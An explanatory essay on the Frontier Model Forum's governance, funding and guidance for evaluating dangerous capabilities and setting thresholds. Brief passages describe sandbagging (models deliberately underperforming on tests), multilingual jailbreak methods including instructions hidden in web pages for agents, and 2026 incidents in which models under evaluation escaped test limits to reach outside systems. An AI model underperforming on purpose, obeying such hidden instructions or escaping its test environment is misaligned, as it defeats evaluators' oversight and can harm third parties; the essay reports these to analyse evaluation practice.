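# The Frontier Model Forum and the norms for evaluating frontier AI models

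## How the Forum was founded and who runs it

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit association of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined ten months later. Its member companies fund it. Its papers cover how a developer should test a new model for dangerous abilities, when the results should lead to safeguards, and what role outsiders should have in the checking.

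When the Forum began to publish, companies were free to ignore the advice in these papers. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since passed laws that refer to "the state of the art" or to "industry-consensus best practices" but leave much of the technical content open. Someone has to define the best methods, and the developers' own association has been writing them down. A company could therefore meet a legal duty by following a paper that it paid for and that its own experts helped to shape. How worrying this is depends partly on who has a say in the papers, and therefore on how the companies set up the Forum.

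### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is, roughly, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's About page counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. This threshold rises as the field advances. Some laws instead use a training compute threshold, which stays fixed until it is amended. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the threshold is 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training) in EU law and 10^26 in California and New York.

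A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. Here that mostly means whether the model could help someone cause large-scale harm, for example by coaching a novice through growing a virus. A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk that a developer sets in advance. A model that reaches it gets more scrutiny or stronger safeguards.

A *frontier AI framework* is a document in which a developer publishes its thresholds, evaluations and safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the developer usually identifies the key risks, sets capability thresholds, assesses whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards where the model could otherwise enable serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI published early examples in late 2023, according to the Forum's technical report series. The practice spread after a summit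 in Seoul in 2024, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with a framework. They also observed that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into its reporting requirements, which allows outsiders to hold companies to what they had published voluntarily.

*Best practice* means the methods that practitioners in a field accept as the best now in use. No fixed procedure produces it, so a group that writes early and in detail has a good chance of shaping it. A recognised standards organisation adopts a *technical standard* under set rules, normally after circulating drafts and collecting comments. The Forum is not such an organisation, and its stated mandate is to "identify best practices and support standards development". *State of the art* is a legal measure based on the most advanced methods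 available at a given time, so a duty tied to it can become stricter without any change to the statute. What it requires under the EU's AI Act is a separate question.

### The founding and the first doubts

In July 2023 President Biden met seven AI companies to seek voluntary safeguards for their products. The White House then announced a voluntary agreement with all seven: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection. The week after the meeting, four of these companies formed the Forum, according to AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum*.

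The founders announced the Forum on 26 July in a joint text, published both as Google's *Frontier Model Forum* post and as a press release from Anthropic (2023). The text gave four objectives: to advance safety research, including "independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety"; to identify best practices for developing and deploying frontier models; to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics and civil society; and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. For the first year, the companies promised a strong focus on a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks.

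The Forum has since dropped some of these plans. Its About page now lists three mandates (best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing), which no longer include the climate and cancer work. The Forum has narrowed its focus to large risks to public safety and security, above all chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Its 2026 site menu has entries for papers, workstreams, a research fund and information sharing, but none for a library of evaluations. Grants from the fund have paid for some benchmarks, which partly substitute for the library.

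Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. The founding text defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excluded every model then on the market, including the founders' own. The later 12-month rule corrected this. The Forum says it deliberately made the new definition wider than the current state of the art so that more organisations could take part.

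Confino (2023) raised doubts about the Forum on the day it launched, suggesting in the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that it might be the first true AI lobby. He interviewed Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying. Fagan's premise was that people who lobby policymakers represent their supporters, and a corporation's supporters are its shareholders. He also thought that lawmakers would have little choice but to listen, because someone who knows how a system was built and what data went into it has an advantage over any outsider. In his view, regulators "will always be behind", though they have the power to make the rules. Fagan concluded that policymakers, not the association, are responsible for preventing undue influence.

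That conclusion fits ordinary lawmaking, in which a legislature hears from the industry and then writes the rule itself. It fits less well when a statute refers to best practice and leaves the industry to define it. A regulator can still reject a weak method when it enforces the law, but that requires knowledge Fagan expected it to lack.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not address the criticism and referred Confino to the press release, while Anthropic did not respond. The release did say that the companies would consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design in the coming weeks. It also said that over the coming months they would establish an Advisory Board, "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", to help guide strategy and priorities.

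There is no public sign that the Advisory Board was ever formed. The Forum's About page describes only an executive director and an operating board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* names the members of the operating board but does not mention advisers. The news list on the Forum's *Publications* page, which runs from the launch to February 2026, has no headline about an appointment. Advisers may have met for a time without publicity, though a board whose members are unknown would still be a poor answer to the worry about influence. It is more likely that the companies dropped the plan.

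### Members and non-members

The Forum published its first paper, a short explanation of red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), on 24 October 2023. The next day the founders announced Chris Meserole as executive director, a post he still holds. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. In its announcement, the Forum described itself as the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said membership would help the company with "identifying and sharing best practices", according to MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*. The Forum's members then included every signatory of the July 2023 White House agreement except Inflection.

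The entry conditions have become more specific since the founding. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a candidate must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It needs a safety review process that can delay or suspend a release, and evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also take part in the Forum's workshops and help fund its safety efforts for at least three years. These conditions have some substance, particularly the one about delay, but they require a company to have a review process without setting a standard for its quality.

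It is reasonable to treat Meta as a current member of the Forum. The best evidence is *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. On 4 June 2026 he listed six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nothing since then points to a departure. Meta is missing from press coverage of the Forum's latest product, a scale published in November 2026 for rating jailbreaks (techniques that get a model past its safeguards). Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* mentions only the four founding companies, and Kumari, in *Explained*, writes that the members "include" OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's absence proves very little, because neither article gives a full list and both also omit Amazon.

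Many developers do not belong to the Forum. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers twelve developers with published safety policies, and six of them are not members: xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. All six Forum members are American, so Chinese and European developers are missing as well. The Forum can therefore speak for six very large firms, but not necessarily for the industry as a whole. A smaller company may lack the resources to use methods that suit a firm with a big evaluation team, and companies with a different approach to releasing models were not represented when the members discussed good practice.

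The Forum's members may do some of their standards work elsewhere. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

### The board, the money and the question of lobbying

An operating board made up of representatives of the member companies oversees the Forum. The annual report lists one person per company:

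| Company | Board member | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director, Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
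| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six have policy or global affairs in their titles, and none has research or model testing. Job titles are weak evidence of how people vote, but most of the people who oversee the writing of best practice handle their companies' relations with governments. There is no seat for an independent scientist, a public authority or a civil society group.

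The Forum's budget is small. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and its About page lists member fees as the source of funding. Split evenly among six members, $3 million would be $500,000 each, but the annual report does not break the fees down. Programmes took between 55% and 61% of spending in the two years, and administration between 35% and 42%. With a budget this size, the Forum presumably relies on its members' staff for much of its expertise, which fits its description of itself as drawing on the technical and operational expertise of the member firms. The members' board seats and shared expertise already keep the Forum close to their views. The threat of withdrawing money is unlikely to be the reason, because the fees are trivial for the members.

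The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, which exist to further the common interests of a line of business. Federal tax law lets such organisations lobby without a cap as long as the lobbying serves those interests, whereas a charity under section 501(c)(3) may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work. The Forum chooses not to lobby. Its About page states that it "does not engage in lobbying", and Meserole told Congress that the Forum has a policy against it.

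Whether the statement is accurate depends on what counts as lobbying. By July 2026 the Forum had published five comments to US government bodies and one congressional testimony. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts testimony before a committee and replies to public requests for comment, so these activities are compatible with the policy. Fagan defined lobbying more broadly, so that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. Meserole promised in his testimony not to advocate specific policy measures, but he also advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels". Many neutral experts would give the same mild advice, but it is still a view about what government should do.

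The no-lobbying policy probably matters less than it seems to. It stops the Forum from asking legislators for a particular rule, but the Forum can still have influence through a statute that already refers to industry practice, just by publishing. The member companies also remain free to lobby in their own names.

### The fund and the information-sharing agreement

Besides writing papers, the Forum has two lines of work. The first is the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund set up in late 2023. The four founding companies paid into it, as did four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to the annual report, a first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive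 behaviour in AI. A second round in November 2025 gave 11 recipients more than $5.2 million, which exceeds the Forum's operating revenue in either reported year.

Some of this money has produced tests that developers can use. The research group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with original micrographs and photographs, to measure whether a model can give practical help when a virus experiment goes wrong. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get access to it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats that follow the steps an attacker would need to take. Non-members designed both, and the fund is the part of the Forum's work where they have contributed most visibly to the methods.

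The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would wind down, the Forum took over. The fund is now less independent of the developers than it was, because a body they control awards its grants for research into how to test their models. Nothing in the annual report suggests that this has skewed the choice of grantees.

The other line of work is the information-sharing agreement, which the member firms signed in March 2025. It covers model vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data; threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes it as narrowly scoped to national security and public safety risks.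 Meserole says the agreement is voluntary and all six members have signed it. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, which is understandable because they compete with each other.

In 2023 the founders spoke of sharing information among companies, governments and other stakeholders. The 2025 agreement is between member firms, but the Forum says it wants to develop information sharing in a way that supports the wider field, so the present scope may be a first stage.

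### How a paper comes about

The Forum's annual report lists four technical workstreams: biology, cyber, AI security (protecting models from theft and attack) and frontier AI frameworks. The 2026 menu on its website adds a fifth, on nuclear risks, and a research update on that subject came out in January 2026.

The process is clearest in biology. According to the annual report, biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies met bi-monthly in a working group to look for best practices on threat models (accounts of who might do what harm, and how), evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. The meetings contributed to three papers between December 2024 and May 2025: a classification of biological safety tests, a scheme for deciding which results to publish, and a paper on the threshold at which a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum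 presents the publication scheme as preliminary thinking across its member firms, and the threshold paper as a record of "emerging industry consensus".

American law now uses a phrase very similar to that last one. Experts from outside the companies attended, but the annual report does not name them. The report also does not explain how the group settles disagreements or whether an outside expert can hold up a text, and it mentions neither a public draft nor a vote. Such a paper shows what the companies were prepared to agree on, but it is much harder to learn what they discussed and left out, or whether the outside biologists wanted something stricter.

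The Forum publishes its results mainly as issue briefs and technical reports. The issue briefs came first, and many have words like "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. The technical reports explain in more detail how a company can implement a framework. The first, on capability assessments, appeared in April 2025. Several reports return to the subject of an earlier brief. For instance, a July 2024 brief on early best practices for safety evaluations preceded the report on capability assessments, and a February 2025 brief on thresholds preceded a June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds. By the end of July 2026, the Publications page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The Forum calls the report series the most comprehensive resource to date on implementing frontier AI risk management.

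The jailbreak scale of November 2026 departs from this pattern. The Forum released it as version 1.0. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

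## What the Forum says a good evaluation is

The Forum has given most of its advice on evaluation in five papers published between July 2024 and July 2026. It is firm about general principles, such as consulting specialists in the relevant risk, but much less strict about procedure. It leaves developers free to skip several steps that would help an outsider tell a careful evaluation from a careless one.

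### The six early practices

The earliest of the five, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* of July 2024, has six recommendations:

| Practice | What it involves | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | Consult specialists in the risk from the design of a test to its interpretation | "should" |
| Systems as well as models | Test both the underlying model and the finished product with its safeguards | "essential" where a product adds safeguards |
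| Marginal risk | Measure the danger a system adds to what people can already find elsewhere | "in many cases", evaluators "should consider" it |
| Prompt sensitivity | Use several kinds of prompt for the same task | "should" |
| Intended use and attack | Test ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse | "essential" |
| Transparency | Release some test questions and keep the rest hidden | "a promising way" to balance openness and secrecy |

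The Forum based these on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member companies, with outside input "where possible". It cites no experiments. Few evaluators would object to any of the six, but they are so general that almost anyone running a serious testing programme could claim to follow them.

The Forum's advice on marginal risk is the most open to argument. Its example is a user who asks how to make explosives. A search engine may already give the answer, so a test should measure how much dangerous information an AI system adds to what a search engine provides. Without that baseline, evaluators would count ordinary textbook facts as a danger. For other harms, such as biased answers, the Forum accepts that the absolute level of risk can matter more.

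Deciding what to include in the baseline is difficult. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), which the Forum sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "other available applications and resources, including non-AI tools" as the baseline. This wording lets a company include its competitors' models. If every company did so, each release might add only a little risk while the total kept rising. A fixed baseline, such as web search without AI, would avoid this problem, and most of the Forum's own examples use one.

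### Two ways of sorting the tests

In December 2024 the Forum published two taxonomies, which mainly name existing kinds of test. The more general one, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, sorts evaluations by method and by objective. It draws on public literature and on experts from across the Forum.

There are three evaluation methods. A *benchmark* is a standard set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, which makes it easy to repeat and to use on many models. Human experts often do the red teaming, though some companies automate it. A *controlled trial* measures a model's effect on people by comparing the results of a group that works on a task with the model's help and a group that works without it.

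The objectives also fall into three groups. A *maximal capability evaluation* estimates the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. A *safeguard evaluation* measures how much dangerous help a user can still get after safeguards are added. An *uplift study* measures how much the model improves a person's performance compared with other resources, normally through a controlled trial. It is important to separate the first two because a model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens will score badly on them even if it can answer them correctly, and someone who gets past the refusal will be able to get those answers.

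Most of this taxonomy describes what developers "typically" or "generally" do, but it also gives some advice. A maximal capability evaluation "should" assume a specific kind of attacker, such as one who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, rather than one with unlimited resources. Safeguard tests are "best conducted" after fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) and again whenever the developer changes the training data or safeguards, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system.

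In its other taxonomy, which covers biology, the Frontier Model Forum uses the same three methods and adds four subjects for testing: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate parts of the work. It divides hazardous knowledge into the stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of an agent and efforts to amplify its effects. This helps a developer notice gaps. A company might test a model thoroughly on textbook biology but never test whether it can help someone obtain restricted materials.

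The appendix to the biology taxonomy lists 18 public documents that describe or mention biological evaluations, six of which involved a controlled study. The list is decent evidence that evaluators were already using these kinds of tests, but it does not show which tests best predict real danger. The Forum does not say how many of the four subjects a developer must cover or what score should cause concern. It planned to match the taxonomy with specific threats next, to find what the existing tests missed.

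### The three types of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers method in much more detail. The Forum defines an assessment as a set of evaluations together with an analysis of what the results mean for risk. Developers need not assess every model. Some exempt models trained with less than a set amount of compute, unless the model has a specialised purpose such as work on biological sequences. Developers typically also skip assessments for models that score well below the frontier on general tests. For the remaining models, the Forum describes three types of assessment, each more realistic and more expensive than the last.

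A *relative capability assessment* infers a new model's risk by comparing it with a reference model that the developer has already evaluated and judged safe, either as it stands or with particular safeguards. The developer chooses benchmarks that track broader ability, that the best models have not yet mastered, and that give consistent results when the wording changes. The Forum's examples from early 2025 include LAB-Bench, which covers practical tasks in biology research, and WMDP, which tests knowledge that might help someone misuse biology, chemistry or cyber tools.

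Next the developer tests both models under the same conditions, with the same prompting. It checks that the test questions were not in the training data and whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer. It also looks for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. If the new model is weaker than a reference model that was safe without safeguards, the developer can treat it as safe. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can apply the same safeguards to it. A stronger model may need a closer look, depending on how near it seems to a danger threshold and how far the developer trusts the benchmarks to predict real-world ability.

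The whole process can take only a few days, but it is easy to misread the result. Suppose a company gives an old and a new model the same 100 biology questions. The old model, already on the market, gets 60% right and the new one 62%. The company might conclude that the two are equally capable and release the new model on the same terms. But 100 questions are a small sample of everything it could have asked, and luck affects both scores. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance error) is

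√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 11.5 points in the old model's favour to 15.5 points in the new one's. The result is compatible with equal ability, but also with a large improvement.

Since both models answered the same questions, the company could get a more precise estimate by comparing them question by question. If only the new model was right on 11 questions and only the old one on 9, the standard error would fall to about 4.5 points. The interval would still include an improvement of nearly 11 points. To show that the models are about equal, the company would have to decide in advance how large a gain it could ignore, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval is below that. With the same scores and the simpler calculation, this would take a little over 2,000 questions.

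Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a large change. If each model is 3 points better than the last, no single step looks alarming, but the fifth successor is 15 points better than the original. The Frontier Model Forum partly addresses this by saying that many developers "may" set in advance a rise in performance, or a period of time, after which they do a fuller assessment. The performance threshold works only if the company measures the rise from the last model it assessed in full, not from the last one it released.

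A *bottleneck assessment* starts from the obstacles that stop most would-be attackers, and it does not need a reference model. Experts study past cases and identify a difficult step, such as the laboratory skill needed for a biological procedure. The developer then builds a test of that skill, sets its difficulty by comparison with human performance, and tries to get the model's best performance on it. If the model cannot help a novice past the obstacle, the developer can conclude that the risk without safeguards is still low. If the model overcomes every obstacle the experts identified, the developer may add safeguards or run a more realistic test. For a model near a threshold, a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.

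The Forum acknowledges that experts may choose the wrong obstacle to test, so that a model fails the test but still helps an attacker in some other way. An attacker can also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at details, while developers normally test each model alone.

A *threat simulation assessment* recreates a substantial part of an attack, with safe substitutes for the dangerous materials. To study misuse by people, researchers give one group of novices access to the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how many in each group complete the simulated steps. To study what a model can do on its own, they can ask it to find and exploit new weaknesses in test software. The developer may then combine the measured uplift with estimates of how many people might attempt such an attack and how likely they are to succeed outside the laboratory. The Forum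 says there is no consensus on how to combine them.

These trials come closest to measuring the actual danger, but they are expensive, and small ones reveal little. Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 5 of 20 succeed with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but the standard error is about 12, so the trial could not rule out either no effect or a very large one. The Forum warns that a negative result may reflect the design of the experiment, and that a larger sample might reveal an effect. It suggests that companies run such studies periodically to learn about the general level of risk, and apply the findings to similar models. This makes sense given the cost, but an old study is a poor guide to the risk from models that have improved since.

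### Error estimates, full ability and human baselines

The Forum recognises that chance affects results, but it does not require developers to report by how much. In its April 2025 report, the Forum says it is "valuable" to consider several aspects of validity, including whether the analysis accounts for statistical uncertainty. It says that the results of bottleneck assessments "may include error margins or confidence intervals", because small differences could affect the judgement. For threat simulations, it lists sufficient sample sizes among its "early candidate practices".

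In its detailed advice on relative assessments, the Forum recommends repeated runs with varied prompts but does not ask for an error estimate. The omission matters especially here because a relative assessment is the easiest way to exempt a model from further testing, and it may depend on a difference of a few points. The Forum argues that even a large measurement error would not matter when a model is far from a threshold. That is true, but a developer has to know roughly how large the error is before it can say that the model is far enough away.

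The advice is more thorough on *elicitation*, or drawing out a model's full ability. A model may answer a simple question poorly but do well with better instructions, more time to reason or access to tools. The Frontier Model Forum lists several "common good practices" for bottleneck assessments. Developers should test a version very close to the one they will release, and work with the staff who did its later training. They should keep a version that rarely refuses requests, and possibly train it further in the dangerous skill. They should also leave a margin for improvement, because users often discover better techniques within months of a release.

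The Forum says evaluators should make enough effort to match what a realistic attacker could achieve. This is sensible, since nobody can try every technique, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgement. A team that assumes a weak attacker can stop early and report a low score. The Forum later acknowledged, in its February 2026 report on cyber risks, that developers' elicitation methods are not standardised, which makes their results hard to compare.

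Human baselines leave similar room for choice. The performance of experts, especially those with doctorates in fields such as virology, "can serve as a natural threshold" for ruling out risk. If a novice using the model still does much worse than an expert, the developer can take that as evidence that the obstacle remains. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only when novices approach expert level.

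A human score also depends on the test conditions. Experts with a full day and internet access will do better than experts with half an hour and no references, and the same model will look less impressive compared with them. The Forum lists access to resources, time, incentives and level of expertise as factors that developers "may find it valuable to consider". It sets no minimum number of participants, so a company could present a baseline from five specialists as the expert level, even though a baseline that small could be very uncertain.

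The Forum also treats *preregistration* as optional. Evaluators who preregister write down their methods, scoring and analysis before they start, which makes it harder to change the pass mark after an unwelcome result. The Forum says some developers "may also at times choose" to do this, but that it can be undesirable because evaluators often discover flaws in a test while running it. They do, but this is not a strong objection, because evaluators can change a registered plan when they have to and record what they changed and why. The Forum also reports that most frontier developers keep their assessment team separate from the team that builds the model, which gives some protection against pressure to find the model safe.

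### Evaluations in other languages

By 2026 most tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks were still in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published in July 2026, raises the concern that attackers use other languages and that safeguards often work less well in them. A user might translate a forbidden request into a language with little training data, mix two languages in one prompt, or write one language in the script of another. Someone might also hide foreign-language instructions in a web page that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) will read.

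The advice here is often firmer than in the April 2025 report. Evaluators should measure whether the model gives users abilities they would otherwise lack, not only whether it follows the company's rules. They should record what expertise, time and tools a user would have without the model. They should also consider local conditions, since the same answer can be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials, and include images and sound where these matter, such as a photograph of laboratory notes.

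No company can test its models in depth in all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The Forum suggests that developers "may" need three tiers: full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum level of safety for those with few resources. Tests of jailbreaks should cover more languages, because an attacker can use a language that few customers speak. The Forum favours questions written by native speakers over translations from English, which can sound unnatural or miss local harms. It wants people with both language skills and technical knowledge to design and grade the tests, and native speakers to play the attackers. Developers should also renew the questions regularly and keep sensitive ones private.

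The most useful advice is about scoring. Developers should report results by language, type of harm and method of elicitation, and say how much the graders disagreed, instead of giving one overall score. If they use an AI model as a grader, they should check it separately in each language. An outsider could verify that a developer had met these requirements. Dividing the results this way also makes error estimates more important, though the Forum again does not ask for them. A test of 1,000 questions divided equally among ten languages has 100 for each, so a comparison between two languages has the same 7-point problem as the biology example.

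This brief rests on better evidence than the 2024 papers, including published studies of how safeguards weaken outside English. It also describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government bodies translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated grading differed materially from human grading in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, and the safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* appears to describe the same exercise, and its subjects are privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The findings support the advice on grading and give good reason to test jailbreaks in many languages, but they provide little evidence about whether a model's knowledge of weapons is greater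 in Japanese than in English.

The evidence on culture is less directly related to the subject. The Frontier Model Forum cites a challenge in which over 350 participants from nine Asian countries got language models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes. It acknowledges that more work is needed on how cultural blind spots affect weapons and cyber risks.

### How the companies test in practice

The Forum drew much of its April 2025 report from what its members were already doing, so finding that they follow it would prove little. Two of the report's examples of a bottleneck test come from members' own system cards (the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a model). OpenAI had compared a model with medical professionals on virology problems, and Anthropic had compared one with people at different levels of expertise on questions about biological weapons. A better question is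 whether the shared guidance has led to comparable results.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed nine public cyber security benchmarks that its members cite in their model cards, system cards and technical reports. Seven of the nine are each listed for only one company, including the only one listed for Microsoft. Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, is listed for Amazon, Anthropic and Meta, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, is listed for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None is listed for all six members. The list is incomplete, so the real overlap may be larger. A company can still compare its new model with its old one on a private selection of tests, as the guidance allows, but a regulator comparing two companies would have few shared benchmarks to use.

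The same report has an appendix of published cyber evaluations, which is also incomplete. Only two entries include an uplift study, both from Meta in 2024. The members' 2025 entries consist of benchmarks, hacking challenges and exercises on simulated networks. These are reasonable tests of what a model can do alone, but weaker evidence of how much it helps a person with little skill, which is one of the two dangers the members' cyber thresholds converge on. Time probably explains much of the gap, since a trial with human participants takes far longer than an automated test.

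The Forum's guidance also covers the safety of the tests themselves. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under evaluation had broken out of the intended limits of a test and reached the real systems of outside organisations. In April 2025 the Forum had warned that a model with autonomous abilities might act unexpectedly "even in controlled settings", and had recommended isolated environments with strict limits on outside access for threat simulations. Its February 2026 cyber report also describes hacking challenges as taking place in an isolated, strictly controlled environment. But these passages do not explain how to check that the isolation works, how closely to watch a test, or when to stop it. The Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives more practical advice, including limits on network traffic and controls that an agent cannot get around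 by persuasion, but it was written for agents in ordinary use rather than for models under test. More detailed guidance might not have prevented the incidents, since a company can also fail to follow good instructions.

The Forum defends these gaps by saying that the science is immature. In 2024 it wrote that researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on, and it describes the April 2025 report as a "snapshot" of current and emerging practice. It says that any other method that rigorously connects evidence to conclusions about safety "may be equally valid". This defence has considerable merit, because benchmarks go out of date, new tools change what a model can do, and a fixed list of tests could force companies to keep running useless ones.

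The defence works less well for error estimates. The statistics are old and apply to any set of questions, however new the model, so a request for confidence intervals would not have gone out of date. The Forum has also treated its snapshot as settled enough for others to build on. Five months after the report came out, it recommended that NIST draw on the report and similar emerging practices for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI within a testing standard. The Forum was also firmer about expertise in that recommendation than in the report, asking for "clear protocols" for bringing in specialists throughout an evaluation. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had extended the series to cyber risks, but its publications list showed no new edition of the April 2025 report.

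## How the Forum treats danger thresholds

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities changes little unless the company has decided what to do about it. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to make that decision in advance when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, as well as companies outside the Forum such as Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

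Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework would state the thresholds at which the company itself would consider a risk "intolerable" and how it would stay below them. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes the companies' promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

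The promise was strict, but each company chose the thresholds that would trigger it. The commitments called for input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but did not set a level of risk. A company could therefore make the promise easy to keep by setting its thresholds high. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led a scientific report for the summit, welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary.

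### From the Seoul promise to a working threshold

The Forum first described what a framework should contain in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in November 2024. It presented five components as a "preliminary consensus among member firms": the four usual steps, from identifying risks to adding safeguards, and governance of the whole process. According to the paper, a company should explain why it chose its thresholds and, "as appropriate", disclose any outside advice it took.

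The Forum was looser than the Seoul text about what happens when safeguards fail. It wrote that companies commit to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment", and in its summary table it asked for a commitment to pause development "or" deployment to the public. Under that wording, a company could withhold a model from customers while continuing to train it or use it internally. The Forum added that such a commitment was "present in all existing safety frameworks".

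Three months later, the Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compared the ways to set a threshold. A *risk threshold* limits the harm itself, usually expressed as a probability and a size. A company might, for example, accept no more than a 1% chance per year that its model leads to a successful biological attack. A *capability threshold* limits what the model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

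A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, but it is very hard to apply. To check the 1% limit, the company would have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how much the model improves their chances. Suppose experts expect between 1 and 10 serious attempts a year, and think the model raises the chance of success in each by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The expected number of additional successful attacks is then somewhere between

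1 × 0.001 = 0.001 and 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per year.

The highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest, and the company's limit of roughly 0.01 lies between them, so the calculation does not show whether the model is acceptable. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures, but AI developers have no comparable data.

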